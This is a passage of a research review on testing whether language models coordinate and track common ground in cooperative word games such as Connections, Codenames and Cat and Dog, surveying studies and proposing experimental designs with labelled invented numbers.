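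Newer models are much better guessers. *The Shared Word* (van Noord and Voors, 2026) presents 200 puzzles, each with three clues to different meanings of one Dutch word, such as "advocaat", which is a lawyer, a drink similar to eggnog, and the surname of a football coach. The two models that guessed in the Taboo study also did badly on these puzzles. Gemma 3 4B scored 15.6 percent and GPT-OSS 20B scored 12.1 percent. People averaged 54.0 percent, GPT-4o 56.3 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol 88.8 percent. When a guesser as strong as Sol misses a clue, it is less likely that it couldn't find the word.

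### Splitting a low reveal rate

Another control is a solo test, in which a model guesses the target word from its own clue, with no record of having written it. If it fails, the clue was probably bad for any partner. The test is more useful when the guesser is a different model. It adds little in self-play, where the guesser is already a fresh copy of the clue-giver.

In an example with invented numbers, two different models play as guessers, and their 200 clues reveal 20 letters, a reveal rate of 10 percent.

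1. The researchers give the partner a dictionary definition of each target word and the letters that were showing. It names 80 of the words, including the 20 that earned letters, and fails on 120.
2. For each of those 120, a dictionary search lists the other words the clue-giver could have chosen. In 90 cases, none of them is a word that both guessers know. In the other 30, at least one is.
3. That leaves 60 clues to words that the partner knew but that earned no letter. In the solo test, the clue-giver fails 15 of these clues and answers 45 correctly.

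| Result (invented numbers) | Clues | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Earned a letter | 20 | None needed |
| No available word that both guessers knew | 90 | Vocabulary |
| Clue-giver chose a word the partner didn't know, though a shared one was available | 30 | Coordination |
| Clue-giver could not answer its own clue | 15 | Clue-writing |
| Clue worked for its writer, but the partner missed it or the setter blocked it | 45 | Coordination |

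Of the 180 failures, 90 come from vocabulary, because the players had no shared word for the clue, and 75 come from coordination. Without those 90 clues, the reveal rate is 20 out of 110, or 18 percent. With two guessers and equally able, independent listeners, the rate can be at most 25 percent. At that rate, the 110 clues would have revealed about 27 letters, only seven more than they did. So most of the 75 coordination failures were unavoidable unless the clue-giver could learn something about the other players.

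The 30 clues to unfamiliar words are the most debatable. They count as coordination failures only if the clue-giver had some way to find out what its partner knew. On the first turn with a new partner, the clue-giver may just have been unlucky in its choice of word.

### Are these abilities part of communication?

Knowing words and following rules are part of communicating, so some would object that it makes no sense to strip them out. Anyone choosing a partner for a real game should care about the total score. Parikh and Ghosal describe Connections as combining knowledge retrieval with awareness of what other agents know.

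A single score can't show which ability a pair lacks. A word list would help a pair with a weak vocabulary but not one that misjudges the setter. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 tests of language models and found that 61 percent were meant to measure something with several components. They recommend measuring each component separately and adjusting scores where missing knowledge would otherwise count against a model.

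*Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests* (Momentè, Suglia and colleagues, 2025) paired games with tests of single abilities. Across eight models, working memory correlated significantly with game scores but not with scores on standard question sets. Eight models are too few to establish what makes a model good at games, and a correlation can't show why a particular clue failed. To find that out, researchers need to run controls with the same words and clues as the match and report the results next to the match score.

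## Choosing the players: copies, different models and people

Every player in GPT-4o's nineteen games was a copy of the same model. Their shared word associations probably helped the setter as much as the partner, and few letters were revealed. Replacing one copy with a different model could change the score a lot, even if no player got better at judging the others.

### Four line-ups

If the clue-giver is a copy of model A, the partner and the setter can each be another copy of A or a different model, which gives four line-ups. When neither of them is a copy of A, it also matters whether they are copies of each other.

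As before, the reveal rate is the partner's hit rate minus the chance that the partner and the setter are both right. If the partner's hit rate is *p*, the setter's is *s* and the correlation is *r*, that chance is

*ps* + *r*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*s*(1 − *s*))

The table uses invented numbers. Copies of A guess the target word from 60 percent of A's clues, and other models guess it from 45 percent. The correlation is 0.7 between two copies and 0.4 between two different models. The figure for copies is close to the rough estimate of 0.73 for GPT-4o. For example, with a copy as partner and a different model as setter, both are right 37 percent of the time, so the reveal rate is 60 − 37 = 23 percent.

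| Partner | Setter | Reveal | Block | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of A | Copy of A | 7% | 60% | 33% |
| Copy of A | Different model | 23% | 45% | 32% |
| Different model | Copy of A | 8% | 60% | 32% |
| Different model | Copy of the partner | 7% | 45% | 48% |
| Different model | A third model | 15% | 45% | 40% |

The clue-giver's clues could be identical in every row. Copies of model A earn three times as many letters against a different model as they do in self-play, so a leaderboard that used only that line-up would make model A look like a very good teammate.

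Putting the second model in both of the other seats, as in the fourth row, brings back the original problem because the partner and the setter now understand and miss the same clues. Researchers with only two models could mistake this setup for a tough test of cross-play, but they need three different models to avoid the problem.

The second and last rows use the same model as setter, so the difference between them, 8 percentage points, shows how much sharing a model with one's partner helps. This comparison doesn't isolate coordination, because the new partner may simply be worse at word puzzles.

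### Swapping the partner and the setter

A better comparison uses the same three models throughout and swaps the roles of two of them. Model A always gives the clues. In half the games B is the partner and C is the setter, and in the other half they trade roles. A knows which model has which role and has some way to learn how B and C differ. Researchers could create a difference by giving B a glossary of invented medical words and C a glossary of invented sailing terms, and letting A see both.

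Suppose B names 50 percent of the target words and C names 40 percent when B is the partner and C is the setter. After they swap roles, C names 47 percent and B names 42 percent. The partner leads the setter by 10 points in the first arrangement and by 5 in the second, a total of 15. If A had ignored which of them was the partner, B and C would have kept the same hit rates after the swap. The partner's lead in one arrangement would then have become an equal deficit in the other, and the total would have been zero. B's general advantage over C can't explain the 15 points, because it raises the partner's lead in the first arrangement and lowers it by the same amount in the second.

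The calculation also requires the partner's answers to blocked clues, and enough games to distinguish the difference from chance. But it comes closer than any other comparison of line-ups to measuring whether a clue-giver adapts its clues to its listeners.

### When copies disagree

The table is based on the assumption that copies understand each other. That is plausible for ordinary word associations, but it can fail badly when players have to agree on an arbitrary signal. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on nine small cooperative games without opponents. The agents were told in their prompts that they would have to coordinate with independently made partners.

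They looked most closely at a game called Cat and Dog:

1. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, which a wall hides from Bob. She can end the game for 1 point, pay 5 points to remove the wall, or use a light on Bob's side, which she can switch on or leave off for free.
2. Bob sees the light, and also the animal if the wall is gone. He can stop for half a point or name the animal. A right answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10.
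3. Alice and Bob share the score.

Removing the wall takes 5 off the score and lets Bob earn 10, so it guarantees 5. Using the light can earn 10, but only if Bob reads it as Alice meant it. The rules don't determine whether "on" means cat or dog. If Bob guesses, and *c* is the chance that he reads the light correctly, the expected score is 10*c* − 10(1 − *c*), or 20*c* − 10. This is more than 5 only when *c* is above 0.75. For strangers with no agreed code, *c* is one half and the expected score is 0, so Alice should remove the wall.

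In one game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini wrote in its reasoning that there was no inherent reason to prefer either meaning and that 5 points would be very safe. It then chose "on" to mean cat, reasoning that an action usually goes with the first option. GPT-5.2 reasoned that the "natural convention" was "on" for dog, never considered stopping, and lost the pair 10 points. Hayler and colleagues describe both models as talking themselves into thinking their choice was natural, though Gemini did not use that word.

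Gemini used the same code every time, so it did well with a copy of itself. To test whether other models could do this, the researchers told them that the other player was an identical instance. GPT-5.2 then removed the wall in about 5 percent of trials, down from about 75 percent, and otherwise switched the light on, whichever animal it saw. A light that is always on gives Bob no information, so he scores zero on average if he guesses. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, had removed the wall more than 95 percent of the time when they saw a dog, but after the instruction they did so only around half the time.

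Expecting a copy to share one's habits is reasonable, but it helps only if those habits exist. Gemini had a stable code that a copy could match, while GPT-5.2 only acted as if it had one. A clue-giver in Connections could make the same mistake if it has been told its partner is a copy and picks an obscure clue that seems obvious at that moment but wouldn't on another try.

Hayler and colleagues paired Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2 with copies of themselves in all nine games and found what they considered high failure rates in seven, including Cat and Dog. The rates ranged from 4 to 53 percent. The researchers counted even 4 percent as high because the games are so simple that they expected almost no failures. Neither model failed more than 2 percent of the time in the other two games. In one, two players have to pass each other in a tunnel, and in the other, they have ten rounds to start choosing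 the same lever.

Models that wrote a program for both roles in advance had even more trouble. In Cat and Dog, programs by Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 9.2 points when one program played both Alice and Bob. When two programs written separately by the same model played together, they averaged −7.5, although this comes from only three pairings. Separately written programs could use different codes even when the same model wrote them. Some programs, by various models, matched "cat" with "on", treating each as the first in its pair. Others treated the light as a binary digit, with off as 0, and matched "cat" with "off".

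### Signals that mean something

Clues in Connections are rarely as arbitrary as a light bulb, but those in Hint-Guess, another game in the study, come closer. Two players hold cards with two features each. The hinter knows which of the guesser's cards is the target and shows one of its own cards as a hint. Sometimes the hinter has an exact match or a similar card. In harder cases, the best hint has nothing in common with the target, and the guesser has to rule out the cards that the hinter would have pointed to more directly.

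Models that chose their moves one at a time did about as well at this game as people, who had averaged 75 percent in an earlier study. Hayler and colleagues also had four models from different companies (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.1 Fast) play with one another in four set scenarios. In three scenarios, they always gave the hint a person would give and always won. In the hardest, they gave that hint 94 percent of the time and won 92 percent of the time. Each hinter played only twelve games per scenario, but the contrast with Cat and Dog is large. Models from different developers coordinated well when the hint's meaning limited what it could refer to, but poorly when they had to invent a code.

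Meaningful differences between options can also lead players to different choices. In one of the study's games, one lever paid 1.01, slightly more than the rest, and another had a big red arrow pointing to it. Either would have worked if both players had chosen it. Gemini 3 Pro's programs reliably chose the better-paid lever, while Claude Opus 4.5's chose the arrow in all six runs. Both choices were sensible, but the two models would have failed to coordinate with each other. The "xenolith" and "xenolithic" miss in Parikh and Ghosal's game is similar, since the clue-giver and the listeners had each chosen a reasonable form of the word.

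Researchers also can't assume that a newer model will be a better partner. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall in 6 to 11 percent of Cat and Dog trials, far less often than GPT-5.2. The effect of more reasoning varied by model. Claude Opus 5 never removed the wall at its lowest reasoning setting but did so 74 percent of the time at its highest, and Grok 4.5 rose from 26 to 49 percent. But GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.2 to 0.9 as its reasoning increased, because it more often assumed a shared code that didn't exist. A report on a match should therefore give each player's model and reasoning setting.

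Hayler and colleagues are cautious about why a player uses the light. The player may have misjudged what its partner would think, or may never have noticed that the two of them had no agreement, and the experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

### Giving everyone the same principles

Putting a short set of written principles in every player's prompt did prove an effective remedy for Cat and Dog. The principles told the agents to avoid any signal that an equivalent one could replace, and any division of roles that the players could just as well reverse. Four models (Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2) played in all sixteen combinations. Average scores ranged from −1 to 7 without the principles, but with them every combination scored exactly 5 in all five of its games. Examples of good play from three other games were much less effective, and some combinations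 still averaged −1.

The principles made the agents too cautious in a ten-round version of the game, where players could use the early rounds to agree on a code and then earn 10 points in each later round. Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 points when paired with a copy of itself, and GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7. When the researchers added the principles, both averages fell to 50 because the agents took the safe 5 points every round.

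Connections has no equivalent of removing the wall. A clue that any reasonable partner would understand would also be clear to any reasonable setter. Written principles could still settle side issues, such as whether to answer with a noun or an adjective, but the setter would have to receive them too. If only the guessers had them, the principles would be the start of a private code, like the numbered list of words that Contact players object to.

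### Changing partners in Codenames

Codenames offers more direct evidence about word clues, although from older models. *Codenames as a Benchmark for Large Language Models* compared matched and mixed pairs in a version with no opposing team. Each pairing played 100 games. A game's score is the number of turns the pair takes to find all its words, or 25 if it loses, so lower is better. The table averages the published results for two word-embedding programs and for the four language models that the study paired with one another: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1.

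| Pair | Average score | Games lost |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe with itself | 5.2 | 0% |
| Word2Vec with itself | 6.8 | 0% |
| GloVe with Word2Vec | 12.3 | 23% |
| Language models with themselves | 10.5 | 15% |
| Language models with one another | 10.9 | 17% |

The embedding programs played almost perfectly when paired with a copy of themselves and poorly when paired with each other, much as in Decrypto. A third program, which combined both embeddings, scored 5.4 when GloVe gave it clues, so partly overlapping embeddings were enough for two programs to play well together.

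For the language models, changing the partner made so little difference that chance could explain it, probably because they had learned similar associations from similar text. Differences in playing style sometimes mattered more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to give ambitious clues covering about two words each. It lost 22 percent of its games with a copy as guesser, 30 percent with GPT-4o, which rarely stopped before the suggested number of guesses, and 18 percent with Gemini 1.5, which stopped early on 18 percent of turns. Gemini's caution made up for Claude's ambitious clues, independently of whether the two models associated the same words.

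If changing partners lowers the score just as little in Connections, the table of line-ups needs revising. Suppose every model names the target for half of A's clues, with the same correlations as before. The reveal rate is 15 percent when the partner and the setter are different models and 7.5 percent when they are copies of each other. It no longer depends on whether either of them is a copy of the clue-giver. A low score in self-play would then come almost entirely from the setter being too much like the partner.

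### Adapting to a partner by trial and error

The embedding programs in that study could not adjust to a partner. *Adapting to Teammates in a Cooperative Language Game* (Archibald and Brosnahan, 2024) describes a Codenames agent that adapts to its teammate. The agent contains several complete players, called experts, which can each have their own word associations. On every turn it picks one expert to give the clue or make the guesses, then scores the result by how many of the team's words the guesser found and what kind of wrong card, if any, ended the turn.

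The agent chooses between experts with a standard multi-armed bandit method, which is designed for choosing repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs. It favours the expert with the best average so far, but adds a bonus for experts it has seldom tried, so that it doesn't abandon a good one after an unlucky start. The agent often did nearly as well as its best expert for a given teammate would have done, even though it knew nothing about the teammate beforehand.

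The agent adapts without representing the other player, since it only needs to learn that expert 3 is doing well, not why. The Bayesian clue-giver that Bills and colleagues built for the same game instead uses each guess to estimate which set of associations its partner has. Both approaches can improve over a series of turns, so a rising score in Connections would not show which one a language model was using. A good result in the swap test would not show this either if the players had plenty of time to adjust after trading places.

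Researchers could instead look at the first few clues after the swap. Suppose B spends twenty turns as the partner, does well with medical words, and then becomes the setter. A trial-and-error learner has recorded only that medical clues earn letters, so it will keep giving them until enough blocks have lowered their average. A clue-giver that has learned that B knows medical words can stop at once, because that knowledge will now help B block those clues.

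### Agreeing without a clue

Two further studies removed the clues and examined whether players could give the same answer. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 models on focal points, the options that stand out to everyone when people have to make matching choices without talking. They took 28 multiple-choice questions from an earlier experiment with about 50 people in each of two cities, Amsterdam and Nottingham. That experiment gave people one of three instructions: pick an option, guess what somebody else picked, or try to choose the same option as a partner.

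The score is the chance that two randomly chosen players gave the same answer, multiplied by the number of options. Random choices give about 1, and perfect agreement on a question with five options gives 5. The table compares scores for picking with scores for coordinating. Each model column pools answers from several large models of the same family.

| Place and instruction | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
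|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

People agreed little more often than chance when they simply made a choice, but much more often once they had a reason to match. The models agreed fairly often from the start, and asking them to coordinate added little. Most likely, people's own preferences differ, so they have to think about what others will choose, while models from the same family agree mainly because their first choices are similar.

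The difference is especially clear on a question whose options were winning champagne, chocolate, money, nothing or a trophy. People's score rose from 1.46 when picking to 4.33 when coordinating, as nearly everyone switched to money. The models scored 2.80 when picking and 2.71 when coordinating, and their most common choice when coordinating was chocolate.

More reasoning did not help here either. At higher reasoning settings, GPT-OSS 120B often wrote a long argument and then chose the first option on the list. That might have worked if both players had seen the options in the same order, but Aharon and colleagues shuffled the order between runs. On a question about years, many models chose 1979 because it was the only prime number. People mostly chose 2000 when guessing what others would pick.

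Cazalets and Dambre (2025), in *Word Synchronization Challenge*, gave pairs of models more chances to converge. In each round, both players say a word and then see each other's, until they say the same one. They may not repeat earlier words, and they lose if they use a nonexistent word or have not matched after 20 rounds. The players were older OpenAI models. GPT-4 Turbo matched a copy of itself in all 20 games, GPT-4o mini did so in 90 percent and GPT-3.5 Turbo in 75 percent.

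Each mixed pair played 40 games. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o mini succeeded 82.5 percent of the time, GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo 60 percent, and GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo 50 percent. Every mixed pair did worse than either of its models had done with a copy. If only ability mattered, a strong and a weak player together would probably score between the two pairs of copies. So similarity seems to have helped, though the samples are small and some losses came from repeated or invalid words.

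Cazalets and Dambre also argue that the models were balancing, that is, looking for a word between their own last word and the other player's, but their evidence has another possible explanation. The models' new words were closer to the midpoint of the two previous words than to the other player's word (for GPT-4 Turbo, the average distances were 0.449 and 0.513). A model that chose words loosely related to both previous words, without trying to meet halfway, would produce the same pattern, because any point equally far from two others is closer to their midpoint than to either of them.

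The comparison between picking and coordinating suggests a similar test for Connections, in which researchers could ask a model for clues to the same target words under three instructions. The first would mention no listeners, the second would describe the partner, and the third would describe the partner and the setter. The same listeners would answer all the clues. If their hit rates barely changed across the instructions, the clue-giver would be relying on whatever came to mind first. A change would not be enough to show good judgment, because GPT-5.2's play in Cat and Dog changed dramatically and got worse when it had information about its partner.

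Connections also turns a focal point into a disadvantage. "Money" is the best answer to the prize question because everybody thinks of it, but in Connections the setter would think of it too. Neither of these studies tested whether models can find something that stands out only to their partner.

### Bringing in people

When a model's partner is a person, shared training no longer explains why they agree. Aharon and colleagues compared the pooled answers of people and GPT-OSS 120B with the answers of people alone. When the task was to coordinate, adding the model lowered the agreement score by 0.54 in Amsterdam and 0.87 in Nottingham. Telling the model that it and its partner were from the relevant city reduced these drops to 0.09 and 0.49.

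A description like that may work without any reasoning about a partner. In the plain picking version, which had no partner to match, the prompt placed the model in Nottingham and asked it to choose as a local would. This made the Qwen models' first choices more alike, raising their agreement score from 1.99 to 2.47. Such a description is still useful to a researcher who wants good results with human partners. But in a test of whether a model can work out what a particular person knows, describing the person's city gives the model part of the answer.

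The hardest line-up for a model is probably a human partner and a setter that is a copy of the clue-giver (third row of the first table). The clues that the clue-giver thinks of first will suit the setter best, so the clue-giver has to look for ones that a person would understand and a language model would not. Such clues may be scarce, since models have read about most things that strangers have in common. A recent local event might work, or a detail from earlier in the match if the setter's software has dropped it.

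Using two people as partner and setter is a fairer test of whether a model can tell individuals apart. Researchers can use the swap design here too, with one person who knows football and another who knows opera. They should recruit many such pairs, because a result from one pair might depend on those two people. Matches played entirely by people would provide the missing human benchmark, and researchers should run some with friends and some with strangers. Friends can use private clues, so their scores would be a poor standard for a model that has just met its partner.

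Full matches with human players take a lot of their time. Having a few dozen people answer the clues from a finished match takes less, and would show whether the clues a model partner got wrong were too hard for everyone or only for that model. But it would not show whether the clue-giver would have adapted to these people, because the clues were written for a different partner.

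## Testing for common ground

Two friends playing against a stranger can give clues about their own lives, such as "Sport I played in high school" for "badminton". Researchers could build a test around such clues by controlling who knows the fact and who knows that the others know it. They first need to work out how much of this knowledge the clue requires.

### Levels of knowledge behind a clue

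The clue earns a letter if the partner knows about the badminton and the setter doesn't. A clue-giver could meet both conditions by luck, but to choose the clue for a good reason, it has to believe that both hold.

A partner who remembers the badminton only has to assume that the clue is true, and will reach the same answer whether or not the clue-giver knows that the partner remembers.

When a clue has two true answers, the partner must also consider what the clue-giver believes the partner knows. Suppose the clue-giver played both badminton and basketball at school. The partner heard about the badminton from the clue-giver, but found out about the basketball from an old yearbook and never told the clue-giver. The partner should say "badminton", because the clue-giver has no reason to expect the partner to know about the basketball.

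The test can go further. If the clue-giver secretly saw the partner reading the yearbook, the clue-giver would have to work out that the partner still expects the answer to be badminton. Each extra level needs a more contrived story, and none of these clues requires common knowledge, which is the endless chain of such levels.

If the friends once talked about badminton over lunch, that conversation gave them the entire chain at once, so a successful clue doesn't show how many levels either of them considered.

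### When many levels are still too few

Some games do need the whole chain. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) describes one in which two players can confirm a fact to each other many times and still be unable to act on it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* describes a game in which two players, Lizzi and Joanna, each choose A or B. A has a 51 percent chance of being the right choice and B has a 49 percent chance, and only Lizzi learns which is right. If it is B, her computer e-mails Joanna's, and the two computers automatically confirm every message they receive, including confirmations, until a message gets lost. Each player sees only how many messages her own computer sent.

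Suppose one message in a hundred gets lost. Both players earn 1 point if they both make the right choice, and a player who chooses B when the other does not loses 2 points. All other outcomes score 0.

1. If Lizzi's computer sent nothing, A is right and she chooses A.
2. If Joanna's computer sent nothing, then either A is right (51 percent) or B is right and the first message got lost (0.49 percent). The first explanation is about a hundred times as likely, so Joanna chooses A.
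3. If Lizzi's computer sent one message and received no reply, either her message got lost (1 percent) or Joanna's reply did (0.99 percent). It is slightly more likely that her own message got lost, in which case Joanna chooses A. Lizzi knows that B is right, but she would probably be alone in choosing it, with 2 points to lose and 1 to gain. She chooses A.
4. If Joanna's computer sent one message and she heard nothing more, she faces the same odds about Lizzi. The argument repeats for any number of messages.

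After ten messages each, both players know that B is right, know that the other knows, and so on through many levels, but they still reason their way to A. If they had heard one public announcement instead, they could reasonably both choose B. *Faulty Communication* found that the result also holds with more realistic timing, and with more than two players who meet publicly but never all together.

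The result depends on how much a player loses by acting alone. In Cat and Dog, the penalty for a misread light was so large that Alice needed to be 75 percent sure of Bob. In Connections, a clue that the partner misses wastes one clue out of about 50, so a player needs much less confidence. An experiment with Connections can therefore test whether a player distinguishes private knowledge from open knowledge, but not whether it distinguishes ten levels from infinitely many.

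The e-mail game also shows that when two agents need common knowledge of something, confirmations of receipt can't replace a single openly shared message that is sure to arrive.

### Planting a fact

Nobody seems to have published a version of Connections with planted facts, so the following design is a proposal. Before the match, the program hands out a fact about an invented person, such as "Mira played badminton at school". No model can have read about Mira in its training data. The fact goes out in one of four ways:

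- Only the clue-giver receives it.
- Both guessers receive it in separate private messages.
- Both guessers receive it in one message, which states that they both have it and the setter does not.
- All three players receive it in a public announcement.

Everyone learns from the rules that a private fact also reaches the partner in one game out of ten and never reaches the setter. A clue-giver with a private fact therefore has the same information in the first two arrangements.

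The predictions below assume that a listener who knows the fact guesses the answer from a clue about it 90 percent of the time, and one who doesn't know it guesses the answer 10 percent of the time. With an ordinary clue, either listener guesses the answer 50 percent of the time. The predictions also assume that guesses are independent.

| Who knows the fact | Reveals, if the clue-giver tracks common ground | Blocks | Reveals, if the clue-giver always uses the fact | Blocks |
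|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clue-giver only | 25% | 50% | 9% | 10% |
| Both guessers, privately | 25% | 50% | 81% | 10% |
| Both guessers, openly | 81% | 10% | 81% | 10% |
| Everyone | 25% | 50% | 9% | 90% |

A clue-giver that never used the fact would get 25 percent reveals and 50 percent blocks in every row.

The total score would be misleading. With equal numbers of games in each row, a clue-giver that ignores who knows what would average 45 percent reveals, while one that tracks common ground would average 39 percent. The first gains most in the second row, where its partner happens to know the fact. Researchers should compare the rows, especially to see whether the clue-giver uses the fact more often when the partner openly knows it.

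The careful clue-giver avoids clues about Mira in the private games because they are less likely to earn a letter. When there is a one-in-ten chance that the partner knows about Mira, such a clue earns a letter 16 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for an ordinary clue. The two kinds of clue do equally well when that chance is 22 percent. Researchers could vary the stated chance and see whether the clue-giver switches to clues about Mira at about that point. With copies of one model, ordinary clues earn so few letters that the switch should happen at a much lower chance, around 6 percent if the correlation between listeners is 0.7.

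The design also saves work because the clue-giver can't tell the first two rows apart, so researchers can collect one clue and give it to two copies of the partner, one with the fact and one without. If the clue-giver's behavior differs between the two rows by more than chance, the program has leaked information that distinguishes them.

In a variation that tests the partner, both guessers learn openly that Mira played badminton, and the partner also learns privately that she played basketball. When the clue is "Mira's school sport", a partner that tracks common ground should answer "badminton". The researchers would then repeat the test with the sports swapped, in case the model tends to answer "badminton" whichever sport is common ground.

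In every variation, the fact must be left out of the prompts of players who aren't supposed to know it. Labelling it secret doesn't work well. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) tested open-weight models on scenes with events that their characters could not perceive, such as a private message to someone else. When the characters had to choose between two places to search, changing which place the inaccessible fact indicated shifted their choices by 49 to 63 percentage points. A written rule about who had access reduced the use of such facts but did not eliminate it.

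The problem also varied with why the character was ignorant. Mistral Small 24B almost never used what was said in a language its character didn't understand, but it repeated private messages in most of its replies. A setter might well block the clue if its prompt contained the badminton fact, even with an instruction to ignore it. The clue-giver's prompt has to contain the fact, and the first row of the table would show whether the clue-giver wrongly treats it as something everyone knows.

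### Personas without numbers

Parikh and Ghosal made players differ in a looser way, by giving their agents personas with details such as profession, age and cultural background. When the prompts told the agents about one another's personas, the agents used this information in choosing their vocabulary and clues. When the prompts left it out, the agents did not seem to look for it, for example by trying clues on varied subjects to see which ones a partner understood.

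Parikh and Ghosal describe what they saw but give no figures. They do not report how many games they ran with personas, how often the clues matched a partner's background, or whether the guessers earned more letters. They also leave the persona prompts out of their appendix, so nobody can repeat the trial exactly.

Even a clear improvement would be hard to interpret, because a persona doesn't remove any knowledge. GPT-4o in the role of a nurse still knows about football. And a clue-giver that has read the word "nurse" may choose medical words because of that word alone. To check for this, researchers could tell the clue-giver that the setter is the nurse. The prompt would still mention nursing, but a clue-giver that understood the situation would avoid medical words.

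The failure to look for a partner's background may matter more in real use, where agents aren't told who knows what. It may simply be because the standard prompt never suggested learning about the other players. Trying five subjects with one clue each uses only a tenth of the usual limit. Researchers could count the subjects a clue-giver tries in its first ten clues, and check whether it returns to the ones that worked.

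### Asking a model what its partner knows

The clembench collection includes a more direct test, a game called Private/Shared. Chalamalasetti and colleagues had a model play a customer with a list of travel details, such as the destination, the date and the class of ticket. A travel agent asks for these one by one. In separate asides, the program prompts the model to answer whether the agent already knows each detail. The correct answer is yes if the customer has already given that detail and no otherwise.

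A model that always answered "no" would often be right, since the agent knows little at the start. The scoring therefore uses Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 when the answers are no better than chance and 1 when they are all correct. The game's quality score is the harmonic mean of kappa and the share of details that the customer gave correctly, so a model that gave every detail correctly but had a kappa of 0 would score 0.

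The results are from 2023 and are weak evidence about current models. GPT-4 finished all 50 games with an average score of 91 out of 100, and Claude 1.3 also finished all 50, with an average of 85. GPT-3.5 scored 73 but finished only 64 percent of the games. If GPT-4 gave every travel detail correctly, its score corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.83. GPT-4 and Claude mainly erred by treating details they had already given as still private.

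A model can answer these questions by searching the conversation for the detail. Keeping a record of what has come up is part of tracking common ground, but it requires little understanding of the other person's mind. The model also never has to act on its answers.

Connections could add that step. After planting the badminton fact, researchers would copy the game into two branches. They would ask the clue-giver in one branch whether its partner knows the fact, and let it give a clue in the other. If the clue-giver says its partner probably doesn't know the fact but still uses it in the clue, it has the information but isn't applying it. A clue-giver that makes GPT-4's mistake would instead fail to use a fact that both guessers openly share.

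### Two halves of a maze

Common ground includes agreement on what words and numbers refer to. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, tested whether models could establish it without a fixed format. They gave 32 models six-by-six mazes, each with a route of about seven to nine steps. In the paired version, each agent had a copy of the map with about half the squares hidden, and the two copies together showed the whole maze. The agents had to agree on every move and could use up to 50 turns.

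Each model also solved mazes alone, once with the whole map and once with both partial maps. Half of the models were close to perfect with the whole map. The second test matters because combining two maps is harder than reading one, even without a partner, and about a third of the models did worse with the partial maps.

Almost every model then did significantly worse when it had to work with a copy of itself. The score in this table is the share of the distance to the goal that the pair covered, so a solved maze scores 1.

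| Model paired with a copy | Average score | Mazes solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.99 | 97% |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.90 | 82% |
| o3 | 0.88 | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.85 | 72% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.55 | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.48 | 23% |
| Grok 3 | 0.41 | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.39 | 1% |

GPT-4.1 mini could solve these mazes alone, but two copies working together almost never did. Claude Sonnet 4's score is probably too low, because its copies sometimes explored separately and the grading program could not track this. GPT-5 did almost as well in a pair as alone, even in 10-by-10 mazes, so the strongest current models may no longer have this problem with mazes.

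In one conversation, two copies of Grok 3 failed because they read coordinates differently. The first agent used (1,2) to mean row 1, column 2, without saying so, while the second put the column first. Neither noticed, because the start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) are the same squares in either order. As with the light in Cat and Dog, being copies did not give the agents a shared code.

The opening messages of stronger models often prevented such mistakes. When o3 went first, it defined a coordinate system, gave the starting position and asked for the missing squares. GPT-4.1 mini explained the map's symbols but not how it would refer to positions. The pair averaged 0.77 when o3 went first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. When o3 went second, it partly copied its partner's style and stopped trying to establish the whole map.

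To measure this more widely, Davidson and colleagues took 50 conversations from each of 53 pairings and had language models label them. A pair scored points for agreeing on the start and goal, for sharing their maps and for merging them, with extra points for doing so at the outset. This grounding score correlated with success in the maze at 0.69. Pairs that planned more than three moves ahead averaged 0.75, compared with 0.47 for pairs that planned one step at a time. But planning ahead helped only pairs that had first established what was on the map.

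The correlation could arise partly because good maze-solvers also write clear messages. The analysis adjusted for model strength, but Davidson and colleagues warn against reading the correlation as proof of cause. In a more convincing experiment, they let o3 write the opening message and then replaced o3 with a copy of its weaker partner. The message raised the weaker model's score substantially, although o3 had seen only half of the map and could not have given away the route. Bringing o3 in later to help two weak models worked less well.

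Extra explanation does no harm in a maze, but this remedy is not available in Connections, because a guesser who explains a clue also explains it to the setter. The maze tests whether agents can build common ground by talking openly, while Connections tests whether they can use what they already share without spelling it out. A model could be good at one and bad at the other.

### Shorter names for familiar things

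People who keep talking about the same things settle on short names for them. Psychologists study this with repeated reference games, in which a speaker describes one of several pictures and a listener has to pick it out. They play many rounds with the same set of pictures. A speaker might start with "the one that looks like somebody kneeling to tie a shoe" and end up saying "shoelace".

Tiredness could also make descriptions shorter, so *Ad hoc conceptual pacts generalize to undiscussed objects* (2025) compared shapes that a pair had already discussed with new ones. Tired speakers would have shortened their descriptions of both, but pairs used fewer words for the familiar shapes in particular, and also became faster and more accurate with them.

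*Talk Less, Interact Better* (2024) adapted this game for language models that can read images. According to *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025), those models did nearly as well as people as listeners, but had trouble shortening their descriptions as speakers. The speaker's task is arguably harder, because a listener can look up "shoelace" in the record of earlier rounds, while a speaker has to judge whether the listener will remember it.

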